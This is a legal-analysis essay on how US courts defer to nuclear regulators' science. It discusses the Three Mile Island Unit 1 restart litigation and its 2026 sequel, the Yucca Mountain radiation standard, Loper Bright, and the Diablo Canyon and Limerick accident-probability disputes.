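The Third Circuit upheld the NRC by two votes to one. Judge Stapleton, writing for the majority, first rejected the argument that section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act gave the opponents a right to a hearing. That section applies when the NRC amends a licence. In his view the 1985 order only lifted a suspension, letting the company use its existing licence again. The 155 conditions temporarily restricted how it could use the licence but did not amend it.

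The remaining question was whether the refusal was arbitrary. Stapleton agreed that the falsification had been serious and needed investigating. But the NRC could investigate it in a separate proceeding while Unit 1 ran, and the reactor had already been shut for more than five years. If the people responsible had gone, more delay would be hard to justify. He said the opponents' only further evidence against Ross was his reputation as a "stickler for details", from which they inferred that he must have known about the falsification. Stapleton thought the inference was possible but that the commissioners did not have to draw it, and he wrote that at some point "proceedings must terminate in outcomes".

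Judge Adams dissented. He thought the order plainly amended the licence, because the company would break the law if it ran Unit 1 without meeting the new conditions. The NRC had even written in its brief that it had "amended the license". In his view, the opponents therefore had a right to a hearing on the leak tests. He also thought the tests were not new evidence, since everybody had known about the charges in 1981 and had postponed dealing with them. Adams wrote that the NRC had "transformed a postponement into a cancellation" by applying the test for new evidence.

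Adams also found the refusal unreasonable on the NRC's own test. The prosecutor had said only that the evidence did not indicate that certain people were involved, which did not clear them. The prosecutor had based the statement on secret grand jury evidence and made it as part of a plea, and Adams suspected that it might have been part of the bargain. The commissioners presumed that every operator and supervisor at Unit 2 knew of the falsification, yet they called it speculation that Ross might have known, although he attended the unit's monthly supervisors' meetings and apparently spoke to its operations manager daily.

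Adams wanted a second hearing on an internal company report about the accident. An early draft had contradicted a false statement the company made to the NRC, and somebody had changed the draft to match. Dieckamp read the statement before the company sent it and thought the argument "kind of thin", but did not intervene. The majority accepted the commissioners' view that this was unwise but raised no significant safety concern.

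Adams seems right about the hearing. If the company can lawfully run the reactor only under 155 new conditions, those conditions seem to amend its licence. Stapleton did not really answer this point. He said in a footnote that he was not deciding whether a restart under the conditions was compatible with the existing licence. He also gave no good reason why opponents should have to meet a stricter test on an issue that the NRC's staff had discouraged them from raising.

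The majority's view of the remedy is easier to defend. By moving nearly everybody connected with Unit 2 away from Unit 1, the NRC did not have to decide which of them had lied. That is a sensible way to make a plant safer when the facts are in dispute, but it does not work for the people who stayed. They included Ross, who the licensing board had said might be the most important member of the operating team for public safety. Adams wanted limited hearings on the leak tests and the report before the reactor restarted, not an indefinite shutdown.

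### Does *Baltimore Gas* cover honesty?

The majority quoted *Baltimore Gas* on deference to scientific predictions, but only in connection with the Aamodts, who believed the accident had released more radiation than the NRC thought. They had surveyed three areas and reported abnormal plants, more cancers than expected, and symptoms of radiation sickness. The Center for Disease Control reviewed their work for the NRC. It found that they had interviewed people unsystematically and had no comparison group, and that the cancers had appeared too soon for radiation from the accident to have caused them.

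A judge can see why a cancer survey needs a comparison group without giving the NRC special deference. The Aamodts' reply was harder to assess. They said much of the instrument data from the first fifteen hours was missing, and that radiation might have escaped by routes nobody was monitoring. If so, the official studies might also be wrong. The court said it should be "at its most deferential" in reviewing the NRC's reliance on those studies. *Baltimore Gas* fits this dispute reasonably well, because it was a scientific dispute about evidence that nobody could now recover.

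O'Connor's argument for deference fits the leak tests badly because she was writing about predictions that science could not yet settle. Whether Ross knew in early 1979 that his colleagues were faking tests is a question about the past, and the usual way to answer it is to question him and the other witnesses under oath. Juries answer such questions without any technical training. Adams made the same point in his dissent, writing that courts seem to have "no less expertise" than agencies in matters of integrity and character. His other reason was that the opponents were asking for a hearing, not for judges to decide whether the managers were honest.

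The majority invoked the agency's expertise without claiming that *Baltimore Gas* covered honesty. It quoted a D.C. Circuit rule that judges will not normally make an agency reopen a matter "peculiarly within its realm of expertise", but did not explain why the truthfulness of a company's managers was such a matter.

The best reply is that a company's fitness to run a reactor is partly a technical question. The NRC can compare a plant's safety violations with those at other plants, and it knows better than a judge whether a training programme will produce competent operators. It also had to predict whether new staff and closer supervision would prevent another falsification, though that prediction was not a scientific one. Judges have good reason to respect the NRC's view on those questions. But that view depended on who had been involved in the earlier falsification, and the NRC had settled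 part of that question from a prosecutor's statement and its own investigators' interviews, which the opponents never had a chance to test.

Courts also have reason to defer less when an operator has been dishonest. The NRC's engineers cannot watch every pump and valve, so they work from readings that the operator supplies. If those readings are false, even good engineers may reach the wrong assessment. In the leak tests, the company's false results hid that the reactor should have been shut down. A court that trusts the NRC's science is therefore also relying on the company's honesty, unless the NRC can check the readings independently.

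The NRC's own conduct was also at issue in the leak tests. Its inspector had found the practice five months before the accident but failed to stop it. At the sentencing hearing, the prosecutor said that the NRC had never conducted a meaningful investigation and had used the grand jury as "a pretext" for avoiding its responsibilities. A public hearing would probably have examined the NRC's conduct along with the company's. This doesn't prove that the commissioners refused one for that reason, but it is a reason for a court to look more closely at the refusal. Another reason is the NRC staff's admission that, if they had known in 1981 what they knew by 1984, they would probably not have endorsed the managers' integrity.

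### Unit 1 after the ruling

Unit 1 went back into service, and in 2009 the NRC extended its licence to April 2034. It ran until 20 September 2019 and, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Crane Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*, operated safely. This record is reassuring about the NRC's decision to allow the restart, but we can't tell from it whether the refused hearing would have been worth holding, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that even a poorly managed plant might run for three decades without one.

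The plant closed because it could not compete economically, not because of any safety ruling. In September 2024 its owner, Constellation Energy, announced that it would reopen the 835-megawatt Unit 1 as the Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years to power its data centres as its use of AI grows. In 2025 the Department of Energy closed a $1 billion loan to help pay for the restart.

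Constellation needs an exemption from the NRC and three changes to its licence before it can run the reactor again. According to Nuclear News' *NRC posts hearing notice for Crane license amendments* (2026), the changes would revise the licence and its operating rules, which are now written for a plant permanently without fuel, as well as the emergency and security plans. All three are expressly licence amendments, so the argument that divided the judges in 1985 does not arise. Opponents could ask for a hearing under section 189(a).

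The right to request a hearing has not led to one. Eric Epstein, who leads Three Mile Island Alert and has campaigned about the plant for more than four decades, filed a request with two contentions in April 2026. The NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Establishment of Atomic Safety and Licensing Board* (2026) describes how the agency's secretary rejected the first as procedurally deficient and sent the rest to a licensing board. On 29 June the board denied the request and ended the proceeding in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026). Epstein's group had lost a similar challenge to the closed plant's emergency plan. Radwaste Solutions' *NRC denies challenge to Three Mile Island’s emergency plan* (2020) reports that the commissioners agreed that the group lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the outcome, and that its contentions were inadmissible. Judge Adams had treated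 section 189(a) as guaranteeing residents a public hearing, but in practice that guarantee depends on how strictly the NRC screens contentions.

The NRC also had to review the restart's environmental effects. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported that the NRC published a draft finding of no significant impact in June 2026 and the final version in September. The Department of Energy office that had made the loan cooperated in the review and issued the finding jointly with the NRC. The department had already lent the project $1 billion, so it had an obvious interest in seeing it finished, although the NRC led the review and the loan doesn't oblige the NRC to approve the restart. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling, neither agency had to consider whether fear of the restart would make people near the plant ill.

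At a public meeting in late July, most of the opponents who spoke said they had lived through the 1979 accident, according to WPSU's *Three Mile Island reactor restart progresses through environmental review, public comments* (2026). Supporters, including a county commissioner and a leader of the building unions, talked about jobs. Epstein criticised the evacuation plan, which federal officials are rewriting, for assuming good conditions rather than snow and blocked roads on the night of a football game. Dave Allard, a former head of the state's radiation protection bureau, said he trusted Constellation and the local emergency services but worried about federal staffing. An NRC official conceded that the agency was "leaner" than a year earlier but said it could still carry out every inspection.

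Earlier that month the NRC had let Constellation store new fuel at the plant before deciding on the restart. The agency said the fuel would stay in storage while it reviewed the company's request. In The National's *Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward* (2026), Epstein said that nobody buys fuel unless they expect a licence, and called the approval "a done deal". Justice Douglas had made much the same argument about Fermi 1 in 1961.

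WPSU reported that NRC staff and Constellation both expected the approvals around May 2027, and the company still aims to restart the reactor that year. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no court case over the restart. If one is filed, the judges will have a much thinner hearing record than the Third Circuit had in 1985.

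## Separating science from law and policy

Deference to an agency's science works only if judges can tell which part of a decision is science. Howard Shelanski, who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, gave an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025). It is a scientific question how much silicosis, a lung disease, occurs at a given concentration of coal dust, but a policy question which concentration counts as "dangerous." If a statute requires the agency to prevent "dangerous" levels, a court may also have to decide what Congress meant by the word.

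Judges are reluctant to overrule a geologist, but interpreting statutes is their job. An opponent therefore has a better chance of beating the regulator if they can find a legal question within a technical one.

### The 10,000-year limit at Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, in the desert about 100 miles north-west of Las Vegas, as a site for a permanent waste repository. The department planned to put up to 70,000 metric tons of waste in tunnels 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. The NRC would decide whether to license the repository, and the EPA would set the limits on radiation. Under the Energy Policy Act of 1992, the EPA's limits had to be "based upon and consistent with" what the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government, found and recommended.

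The Academy reported in 1995 that the limit should apply when the risk was greatest. People near the site might not receive the highest doses for tens or even hundreds of thousands of years. The rock would stay stable for about a million years, and the Academy thought scientists could assess most physical and geological aspects of the repository over that period. It found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years, the cutoff in the EPA's general waste standards, and repeated an earlier committee's complaint that this cutoff made compliance rather easy.

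In 2001 the EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. The department had to show that, during that period, a hypothetical person living near the site would receive no more than 15 millirems a year from the repository, about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. It also had to calculate and publish the peak dose after 10,000 years, but no limit applied to that dose.

Some of the EPA's reasons were scientific. It doubted that computer models could reliably project so far ahead, and thought the Academy had not fully addressed changes in climate or in how people would live. Other reasons were about policy. The EPA already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste, and many foreign repository programmes used the same period. It also said a shorter period put more emphasis on things people could control, such as the repository's design.

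Nevada and several environmental groups argued that the limit conflicted with the 1992 Act and was arbitrary. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit agreed with them on the first ground and did not consider the second. It applied the two-step test from *Chevron*, the 1984 precedent on unclear statutes. The judges first found that Congress had not clearly settled the question, because earlier cases had treated both "based on" and "consistent with" as flexible. They then found the EPA's reading unreasonable, because the agency had adopted the limit that the Academy rejected.

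The EPA replied that the Academy itself had said the choice of period had "policy aspects". The judges thought this remark was far too weak a reason to ignore the recommendation. If the EPA had started from the time of peak dose and then adjusted the standard for its policy concerns, they wrote, this "might be a very different case". The EPA could still do that, or ask Congress to change the law.

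The court therefore never decided whether anyone can predict the movement of radioactive water half a million years ahead. If Nevada had argued only that the limit was arbitrary, the EPA would have had a fair chance of winning, since its doubts about the models were the kind of judgment O'Connor told judges to respect. But Congress had named the Academy as the scientific authority on Yucca Mountain, so the EPA could not win by disputing the Academy's scientific judgment.

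The EPA won on a technical question in the same case. It had assumed that the hypothetical person lived about 18 kilometres south of the repository, in the direction the ground water flows. Nevada said people might settle closer and receive higher doses. The EPA answered that the water there lay more than 300 feet down, too deep for farmers to pump at a profit. It said people living closer might drink more heavily contaminated water but would not grow food with it, so their total dose would be lower. The D.C. Circuit checked the drilling costs and dose estimates and upheld the assumption, citing the "extreme degree of deference" it owed an agency evaluating scientific data.

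Yet the EPA had assumed that present conditions would last indefinitely. The judges called this assumption "odd", but Nevada had not challenged it. A forecast of what farmers will pay for water in 9,000 years is surely no more reliable than a geological one.

Agencies sometimes win on questions of law. Nevada and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, made six statutory arguments against the EPA's rule, and the court rejected five. It also rejected every argument it decided about the EPA's evidence, so the only part of the rule it struck down failed on a point of law.

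The judges had not said whether the project's science was sound, but both sides presented the result as a verdict on it. According to Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain*, the energy secretary said the project's scientific basis was sound, while Nevada's attorney general said the court had recognised that the project was not "rooted in sound science". The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirems for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirems from then until a million years. The EPA accepted the Academy's period but allowed more than six times the dose in the later years.

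### What *Loper Bright* changed

The EPA lost the Yucca Mountain case under *Chevron*, which favoured agencies by requiring judges to accept any permissible agency reading of an unclear statute, even if they thought another reading was better. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute about whether fishing companies had to pay for federal observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires "the reviewing court" to "decide all relevant questions of law". He said this applied to technical statutes too. Judges may still use an agency's reading as guidance, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since, but they no longer have to follow it.

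Roberts explained that deference to an agency's findings of fact and policy choices survives because the same section sets deferential tests for them, but none for questions of law. This reasoning leaves *Baltimore Gas* intact, since that case was about a prediction. In *Does Loper-Bright Mean The End Of Deference To Agency Expertise?* (2025), the environmental lawyer Seth Jaffe made the same point about scientific judgments generally. He argued that courts defer to agencies on science because the Administrative Procedure Act requires it, so the end of *Chevron* gives them no reason to stop. He was answering a news article that doubted whether judges were ready for scientific disputes and noted that Justice Gorsuch had just confused nitrous oxide, an anaesthetic, with nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air.

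Congress can also give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" in a statute, or by telling the agency to define a term. One of Roberts's examples was a law that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the NRC defines it. Judges decide whether Congress gave the agency discretion and how far it extends, and then check that the agency used it rationally.

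The Atomic Energy Act's safety standard, "adequate protection", probably works this way. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC, told the National Academies workshop that Congress "had no idea what the regulatory regime should be" in 1954 and so gave the agency broad authority. If so, *Loper Bright* changes little when the NRC decides that a reactor is safe enough. A challenger could still argue that the NRC considered a factor the Act does not allow, and judges would now decide that question themselves.

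Judge David Barron warned the same workshop that questions mixing fact and law would become harder. His example was a 1944 case about whether newsboys were "employees" of a newspaper company. The meaning of "employee" is a legal question, and the boys' hours and wages are facts, but deciding whether the boys are employees involves both. David Tatel, who wrote the part of the Yucca Mountain opinion on the 10,000-year limit and has since retired, said the results might be much the same as before if judges gave real weight to long-standing agency interpretations, but he doubted that judges would.

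Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, points out that judges use "expertise" to mean familiarity with running a programme, an understanding of what a statute originally meant, skill in making policy, and technical competence. Emily Hammond, who published the 2011 study of super-deference under the name Meazell, wrote the paper before the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*. The decision weakens an agency's claim to know what Congress meant much more than its claim to technical knowledge, such as how steel corrodes.

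Hammond thinks technical competence deserves respect within ordinary hard-look review, but she sees little justification for super-deference. She found that the Supreme Court had last relied on O'Connor's passage in 1989, but the Court has since relied on it again in *Seven County*.

### A licence to store waste in Texas

With no permanent repository open, private companies offered to store spent fuel temporarily. In 2021 the NRC gave one of them, Interim Storage Partners, a renewable 40-year licence for a site in West Texas, away from any reactor. The state of Texas and Fasken Land and Minerals, a business in the surrounding Permian Basin oil region, challenged the licence in the Fifth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for Texas. They argued that Congress had never let the NRC license private storage away from reactors, which did not require them to show that the storage would be unsafe.

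The Fifth Circuit agreed in 2023 and cancelled the licence. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The D.C. and Tenth Circuits had taken the opposite view of the NRC's powers, according to Hogan Lovells' *Supreme Court decides interim storage case on procedural grounds* (2025).

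The Hobbs Act, a federal statute, lets only a "party aggrieved" by an NRC licensing order challenge the order in court. Texas had sent the NRC comments but had not asked to join the licensing proceeding, and the NRC had refused Fasken's request to join. The Fifth Circuit held that challengers did not need to have been parties to the proceeding when an agency had exceeded its powers.

The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in June 2025 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, 2025). Justice Kavanaugh wrote that only the applicant and those the NRC admits are parties to a licensing proceeding. Anyone the NRC turns away can challenge that refusal in court, but Fasken had done so and lost, and Texas had never tried. The justices did not decide whether the NRC could license the site, though the majority made clear that it disagreed with the Fifth Circuit.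 The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that these remarks are not binding and that the NRC's authority remains uncertain.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have let both challengers, Texas and Fasken, sue. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) reports that he thought the majority's definition of a party was mechanical, since a large waste site in the Permian Basin plainly affected them both. On the merits, he read the Nuclear Waste Policy Act as allowing temporary storage only at a reactor or on federal land. The West Texas site met neither condition, so he thought the licence was unlawful.

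The decision restored the licence. The justices told the Fifth Circuit to deny or dismiss the challenge, and on 30 June they vacated that court's judgment in a companion case that raised the same questions, according to SCOTUSblog.

*Loper Bright* requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, but they can do so only if somebody is entitled to bring the question to them. The NRC initially decides who becomes a party. If it screens objectors strictly, as it did with Epstein's contentions about the Three Mile Island restart, it can keep legal as well as scientific arguments away from the courts. A rejected objector can still appeal, but the appeal may be about whether the NRC should have admitted them rather than whether the licence is lawful.

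### California's moratorium

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate the dangers of radiation. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), a day after it ruled against the residents near Three Mile Island.

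Justice White agreed with the utilities that a state may not regulate radiation safety. But Congress had left the states their traditional power to decide whether they needed a power station and whether it was worth the money. California argued that without a way to dispose of spent fuel, reactors might run out of storage space and have to close, or their costs might rise unpredictably. White accepted this as an economic reason. The NRC had concluded that it was safe to keep licensing reactors before anyone had solved the waste problem, but this did not mean they were a sensible investment.

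The same uncertainty about waste raised a safety question for the NRC and an economic one for California, and the Court upheld the state's law because the state gave an economic reason for it. White declined to look for the legislators' true motives, since different legislators vote for different reasons. This gives a state that fears radiation an incentive to cite economic concerns, much as *Baltimore Gas* gives an agency an incentive to describe its policy as science. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have avoided the problem by letting states refuse new reactors for safety reasons too.

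Judges have not always accepted a state's stated reason for a law. In 2013 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont, struck down state laws that could have closed the Vermont Yankee reactor. The court concluded from the legislative record that Vermont was mainly worried about radiation.

### A test, and a case that resists it

George Gray, a former science adviser at the EPA, urged the National Academies workshop to distinguish science, law, policy and "science policy", which usually means choosing what to assume when the evidence is incomplete. The AEC's staff made such a choice when they assumed that all the krypton in spent fuel would escape. Gray's categories resemble the four kinds of question in the Fermi 1 decision, but a judge still needs a way to tell the categories apart.

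One way is to take each disputed step in a decision and ask what would show that the agency was wrong.

- If the wording of a statute would show it, the question is legal. Judges should answer it themselves, using the agency's view as advice.
- If a measurement or a better study would show it, even one that nobody can carry out yet, the question is scientific. Judges should check that the agency considered the evidence and answered serious objections, and then accept its conclusion.
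- If no evidence could show it, the agency has made a choice. Judges should ask whether Congress left that choice to the agency, and whether the agency admitted making it and gave reasons.

It makes sense to start with the statute, because it may have removed the regulator's choice. At Yucca Mountain, when the radiation dose would peak was a scientific question, and how large a dose to tolerate was a policy choice. The court held that the 1992 Act did not let the EPA end the compliance period at 10,000 years, although that had also looked like a policy choice.

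The test also works for the zero-release assumption. The staff's estimate of how often a fault would cut through a salt bed was scientific. Treating a small, uncertain risk as zero was a policy choice, and whether NEPA allowed it was a legal question.

*Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2023, is much harder to classify. The Endangered Species Act required the fisheries service to use the best available science to judge whether lobster fishing threatened the North Atlantic right whale. The service did not know how many whales died in lobster gear, so it made cautious assumptions that attributed many deaths to the fishery. It then required the lobstermen to change their methods. The service cited *Baltimore Gas* and said Congress had wanted endangered species to have the benefit of the doubt.

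No measurement could settle the matter at the time, and choosing a cautious assumption is ordinary science policy, but the court treated the dispute as legal. It held that the Act required the service to predict what was likely and did not authorise a bias in favour of the species. It wrote that a scientific consultant has no business choosing "whales over people". If the service could not make a reasoned prediction of some harm, it had to disregard that harm.

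Hammond thinks the court was badly wrong. Statutes rarely say what to assume when data are missing, and she argues that Congress trusts agencies to decide, as the D.C. Circuit had accepted for leaded petrol in *Ethyl*. If agencies can't make cautious assumptions where a statute is silent, they will struggle to act against any danger that science has not yet measured.

The court has a partial answer, because the service had based its caution on what Congress wanted, and judges can fairly check an agency's claim that the law requires its assumption. But the court also supplied its own assumption, that a harm too uncertain to predict counts as zero. The Act does not expressly state either assumption.

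## Very unlikely accidents before the courts

A regulator can also exclude a danger because it thinks it too improbable to matter. Judges have to allow some of this, since nobody could license anything if every conceivable disaster needed a hearing. But the method of calculation can make a probability look tiny. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit split five to four over such a calculation, in a case about a reactor three miles from an earthquake fault.

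### The fault near Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) received permits in 1968 and 1970 to build two reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the central Californian coast. It believed the nearest significant fault was 18 to 20 miles away. A few years later, companies exploring for oil offshore found the Hosgri fault, which passes within three miles of the site. Local opponents asked the AEC to stop construction, but it let work continue. The NRC's appeal board approved the earthquake design in June 1981. That autumn PG&E and NRC staff discovered design errors, and the NRC suspended the plant's first licence. Professionals spent more than two million hours reanalysing and modifying the design before the NRC approved full-power operation in August 1984.

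By then the dispute was also about evacuation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had adopted a rule against licensing any reactor without "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. A residents' group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted a hearing on whether the emergency plan would work if an earthquake had blocked the roads and cut the telephone lines.

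The NRC refused. It had decided in 1981, in a case about another Californian plant, that the rule did not require it to consider earthquakes. The licensing board at Diablo Canyon then excluded all evidence about them. PG&E had already commissioned a study of the problem at the NRC staff's request and tried to submit it. The board admitted only the part on evacuation times, with every reference to earthquakes blacked out.

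The NRC gave three reasons. The plant's design made it extremely unlikely that an earthquake would cause a release. Earthquakes strong enough to disrupt an evacuation were too infrequent to need specific planning. And the plan already allowed for fog, storms and heavy rain, so it had some flexibility to deal with earthquakes too.

Judge Bork's majority opinion in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986) upheld the refusal. He held that judges must accept an agency's reading of its own rule unless the reading is plainly inconsistent with the wording. The rule's phrase "reasonable assurance" left the NRC plenty of room for interpretation. The Supreme Court has since narrowed that kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), so the NRC could not count on as much of it today.

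### How the majority reached 1 in 6.5 million

Bork also had to decide whether ignoring earthquakes was arbitrary. He used a yearly chance of 1 in 50 for an earthquake of any size at San Luis Obispo, and 1 in 100,000 for a core melt serious enough to make people shelter or leave. He then calculated as follows.

- Multiplying the two gives 1 in 5 million, the chance of both in a particular year.
- Over an operating life of 40 years, the chance is 40 times greater, or 1 in 125,000.
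- Dividing by 52 gives the chance of both in the same week at some point in those 40 years, which is 1 in 6.5 million.

The arithmetic is correct if the events are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more likely. Bork repeated the calculation for the "operating basis earthquake", the strongest that engineers could reasonably expect during the plant's life. According to the NRC's record, an earthquake of that strength would occur once in 275 years or less often, which gives a probability of 1 in 35.75 million. He called the danger "for any practical purpose, non-existent".

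The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. The accident figure was a representative one from a 1982 technical report, not an estimate for Diablo Canyon. Bork did not explain the 1 in 50, but he had just counted four earthquakes at or near San Luis Obispo in 200 years, using a published history that was not in the NRC's record. That history lists only earthquakes that people noticed and wrote down, so it can't give the rate for earthquakes of all sizes.

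Judge Wald, dissenting, found much higher figures in the record. One exhibit predicted 45 earthquakes of magnitude 5 and six of magnitude 6 in the Diablo Canyon area over the next fifty years. The exhibit may have covered a wider area than Bork's list. With 45 earthquakes in fifty years instead of one, Bork's answer becomes about 1 in 144,000.

Bork's result also depends on his choice of a one-week period. He noted that the odds would be even longer for a 48-hour period. But a collapsed bridge can close a road for months. If repairs took three months, the chance of an accident while the road was closed would be 1 in 500,000, using his other figures.

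### Why the dissent called the figure deceptive

Wald objected that the majority had factored in how unlikely an accident was, even though the purpose of an emergency plan is to prepare for one. Her objection would hold even if every input were right. When the NRC proposed its rule in 1979, it said that Three Mile Island had shown why good sites and good engineering were not enough.

Her point is easier to see if we split the 1 in 6.5 million into two parts. Over 40 years, the chance of an accident is 1 in 2,500. If there is an accident, the chance of an earthquake in the same week is 1 in 2,600. By adopting the rule, the NRC had already decided to plan for the accident, so only the second figure is relevant to whether the plan should allow for an earthquake.

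Counting the low probability of the accident itself would also exclude dangers that the NRC did consider. Wald calculated that an accident and a once-in-100-years flood would occur in the same year only once in ten million years, yet Diablo Canyon's own evacuation study had covered floods of that size. An earthquake expected once in 275 years is not much rarer than such a flood.

Bork had a better argument when he compared earthquakes directly with the weather. Dense fog occurred about 88 times a year, 24,200 times as often as the operating basis earthquake. Heavy rain fell on up to 25 days a year, 6,875 times as often as the earthquake. He thought the NRC could reasonably plan for common events and ignore rare ones, even if some events on either side of the dividing line were much alike. The Mothers for Peace had the burden of proof, but when the judges asked their lawyer to name other rare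 natural events that the NRC had considered, he could not. Wald found her examples by reading the agency's past decisions herself.

But the comparison depends on severity as well as frequency. Fog slows drivers down, while an earthquake may destroy the road. The record contained an estimate that fog could lengthen an evacuation to about ten hours, but no estimate for an earthquake, because the board had refused to hear one. Bork thought common sense showed that the plan's radios, helicopters and boats would be useful after an earthquake. They probably would be, but they could be useful without being enough.

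Wald also pointed out that the NRC had never made this calculation. Its staff and PG&E had made versions of it, but in its decision the NRC said only that disruptive earthquakes were infrequent. Under *State Farm*, judges may not uphold an agency's decision for reasons the agency did not give. Bork replied that the NRC had said it agreed with its staff. According to Wald, the staff paper it agreed with contained no such figures.

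### If the earthquake causes the accident

People living three miles from a fault are more likely to worry that one earthquake will damage both the reactor and the roads. To estimate that risk, we multiply the number of earthquakes expected in 40 years by the chance that each one is accompanied by an accident. For the operating basis earthquake, the expected number is 40 divided by 275, or about 0.15. The first row below uses the majority's assumption of independence, and the others are illustrations.

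| Chance of an accident in the week of the earthquake | Chance of both over 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5.2 million (independent events) | 1 in 35.75 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 687,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 68,750 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,875 |

Even if the plant failed in only 1 of every 1,000 such earthquakes, the danger would be 5,200 times greater than the majority calculated. That failure rate is compatible with Bork's figure for accidents, since earthquakes would then cause a little over a third of them.

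Bork set this possibility aside because he thought the NRC had already dealt with it. Engineers had designed the plant to withstand a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, the strongest expected at the site. After extensive hearings, the NRC found that the plant would survive such an earthquake without a dangerous release, and the Mothers for Peace did not challenge that finding on appeal. The three judges who first heard the case had unanimously treated the chance of an earthquake causing an accident as "so small as to be rated zero", and that part of their ruling still stood. Judges don't normally reopen an uncontested finding, so this was a respectable legal reason, but it does not show that the events are independent.

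Wald, who had been one of those three judges, replied that the finding was about design, while an emergency plan is for when the design fails. She thought it circular to leave earthquakes out of the plan because the plant could withstand them. The errors found in 1981, months after the appeal board approved the earthquake design, support her. She accepted that the NRC could ignore earthquakes above magnitude 7.5, which were extremely unlikely and would do so much damage that an emergency plan would hardly help. The licensing board expected a magnitude 7.5 earthquake about once in 100,000 years. The majority gave the same figure for the accident itself, which the NRC did plan for, so rarity alone can't explain the difference in treatment.

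Wald seems right about the probability, but the majority's legal position was stronger because courts then deferred heavily to an agency's reading of its own rule. Still, a hearing would have added little burden, because PG&E's study was ready and the witnesses were already testifying.

The Mothers for Peace also asked the judges to read transcripts of the closed meeting at which the commissioners discussed earthquakes. Bork refused because the group had no separate evidence of bad faith. Mikva agreed because he had seen no sign of bad faith in the part disclosed to the court, but he compared Bork's requirement of separate evidence to a bank that lends only to people who don't need loans. Sandy Silver, a member of the group, said the transcripts would have shown that the commissioners were mainly worried about PG&E's finances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Didn't Need Diablo Quake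 Hearing, Court Says*.

### Limerick

In 1989 the Third Circuit refused to make a finding that the NRC had not made itself. The case was about the Limerick plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia. The NRC's staff expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of the plant by 2000. A citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, wanted the NRC's environmental statement to cover design changes that would make a severe accident less harmful. One was a filtered vent, which releases steam and gas through filters before the pressure can burst the building around the reactor.

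The government had changed its mind about such accidents. In 1971 the AEC proposed to treat them as too unlikely to study under NEPA, and the courts accepted this. But a major study in 1975 suggested that they were more likely than people had thought, and in 1980, after Three Mile Island, the NRC told its staff to include them in environmental statements. Five years later, in its *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants*, the NRC announced that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and excluded further measures against severe accidents from hearings on individual plants. It relied on this statement when it refused to consider the changes at Limerick.

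In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the Third Circuit held that a policy statement could not replace a study (Becker 1989). The NRC had told the court that the statement was not a binding rule, so the agency had to defend the policy afresh in each case. It had not done so, and the statement contained no finding about what any design change would cost or achieve. The court also distinguished *Baltimore Gas*, where all the waste was supposed to go to a common repository. The risk of a reactor accident depends on the reactor's location, because risk is probability multiplied by severity. An accident near Philadelphia is therefore a greater risk than an equally probable one in open country.

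The NRC's lawyers asked the court to uphold the decision anyway, because NEPA does not require agencies to study "remote and speculative" dangers. Becker refused, since the NRC had never found that severe accidents were remote and speculative. He made unusual use of O'Connor's passage about the frontiers of science, reasoning that if a prediction needs the agency's expertise, judges should not make it for the agency. This is a good answer to what the majority did in the Diablo Canyon case.

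Estimates of accident risk depend heavily on which event an agency measures. Becker reported Commissioner Asselstine's objection that the NRC itself put the chance of another accident at least as bad as Three Mile Island at "50-50" over the next 20 years. That is about 1 in 3,000 a year for each of the roughly 100 American reactors then running, more than thirty times the figure that Bork used. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because fuel can melt without a large release of radioactive material. But judges who saw only one estimate would form a very different idea of reactor safety from judges who saw only the other.

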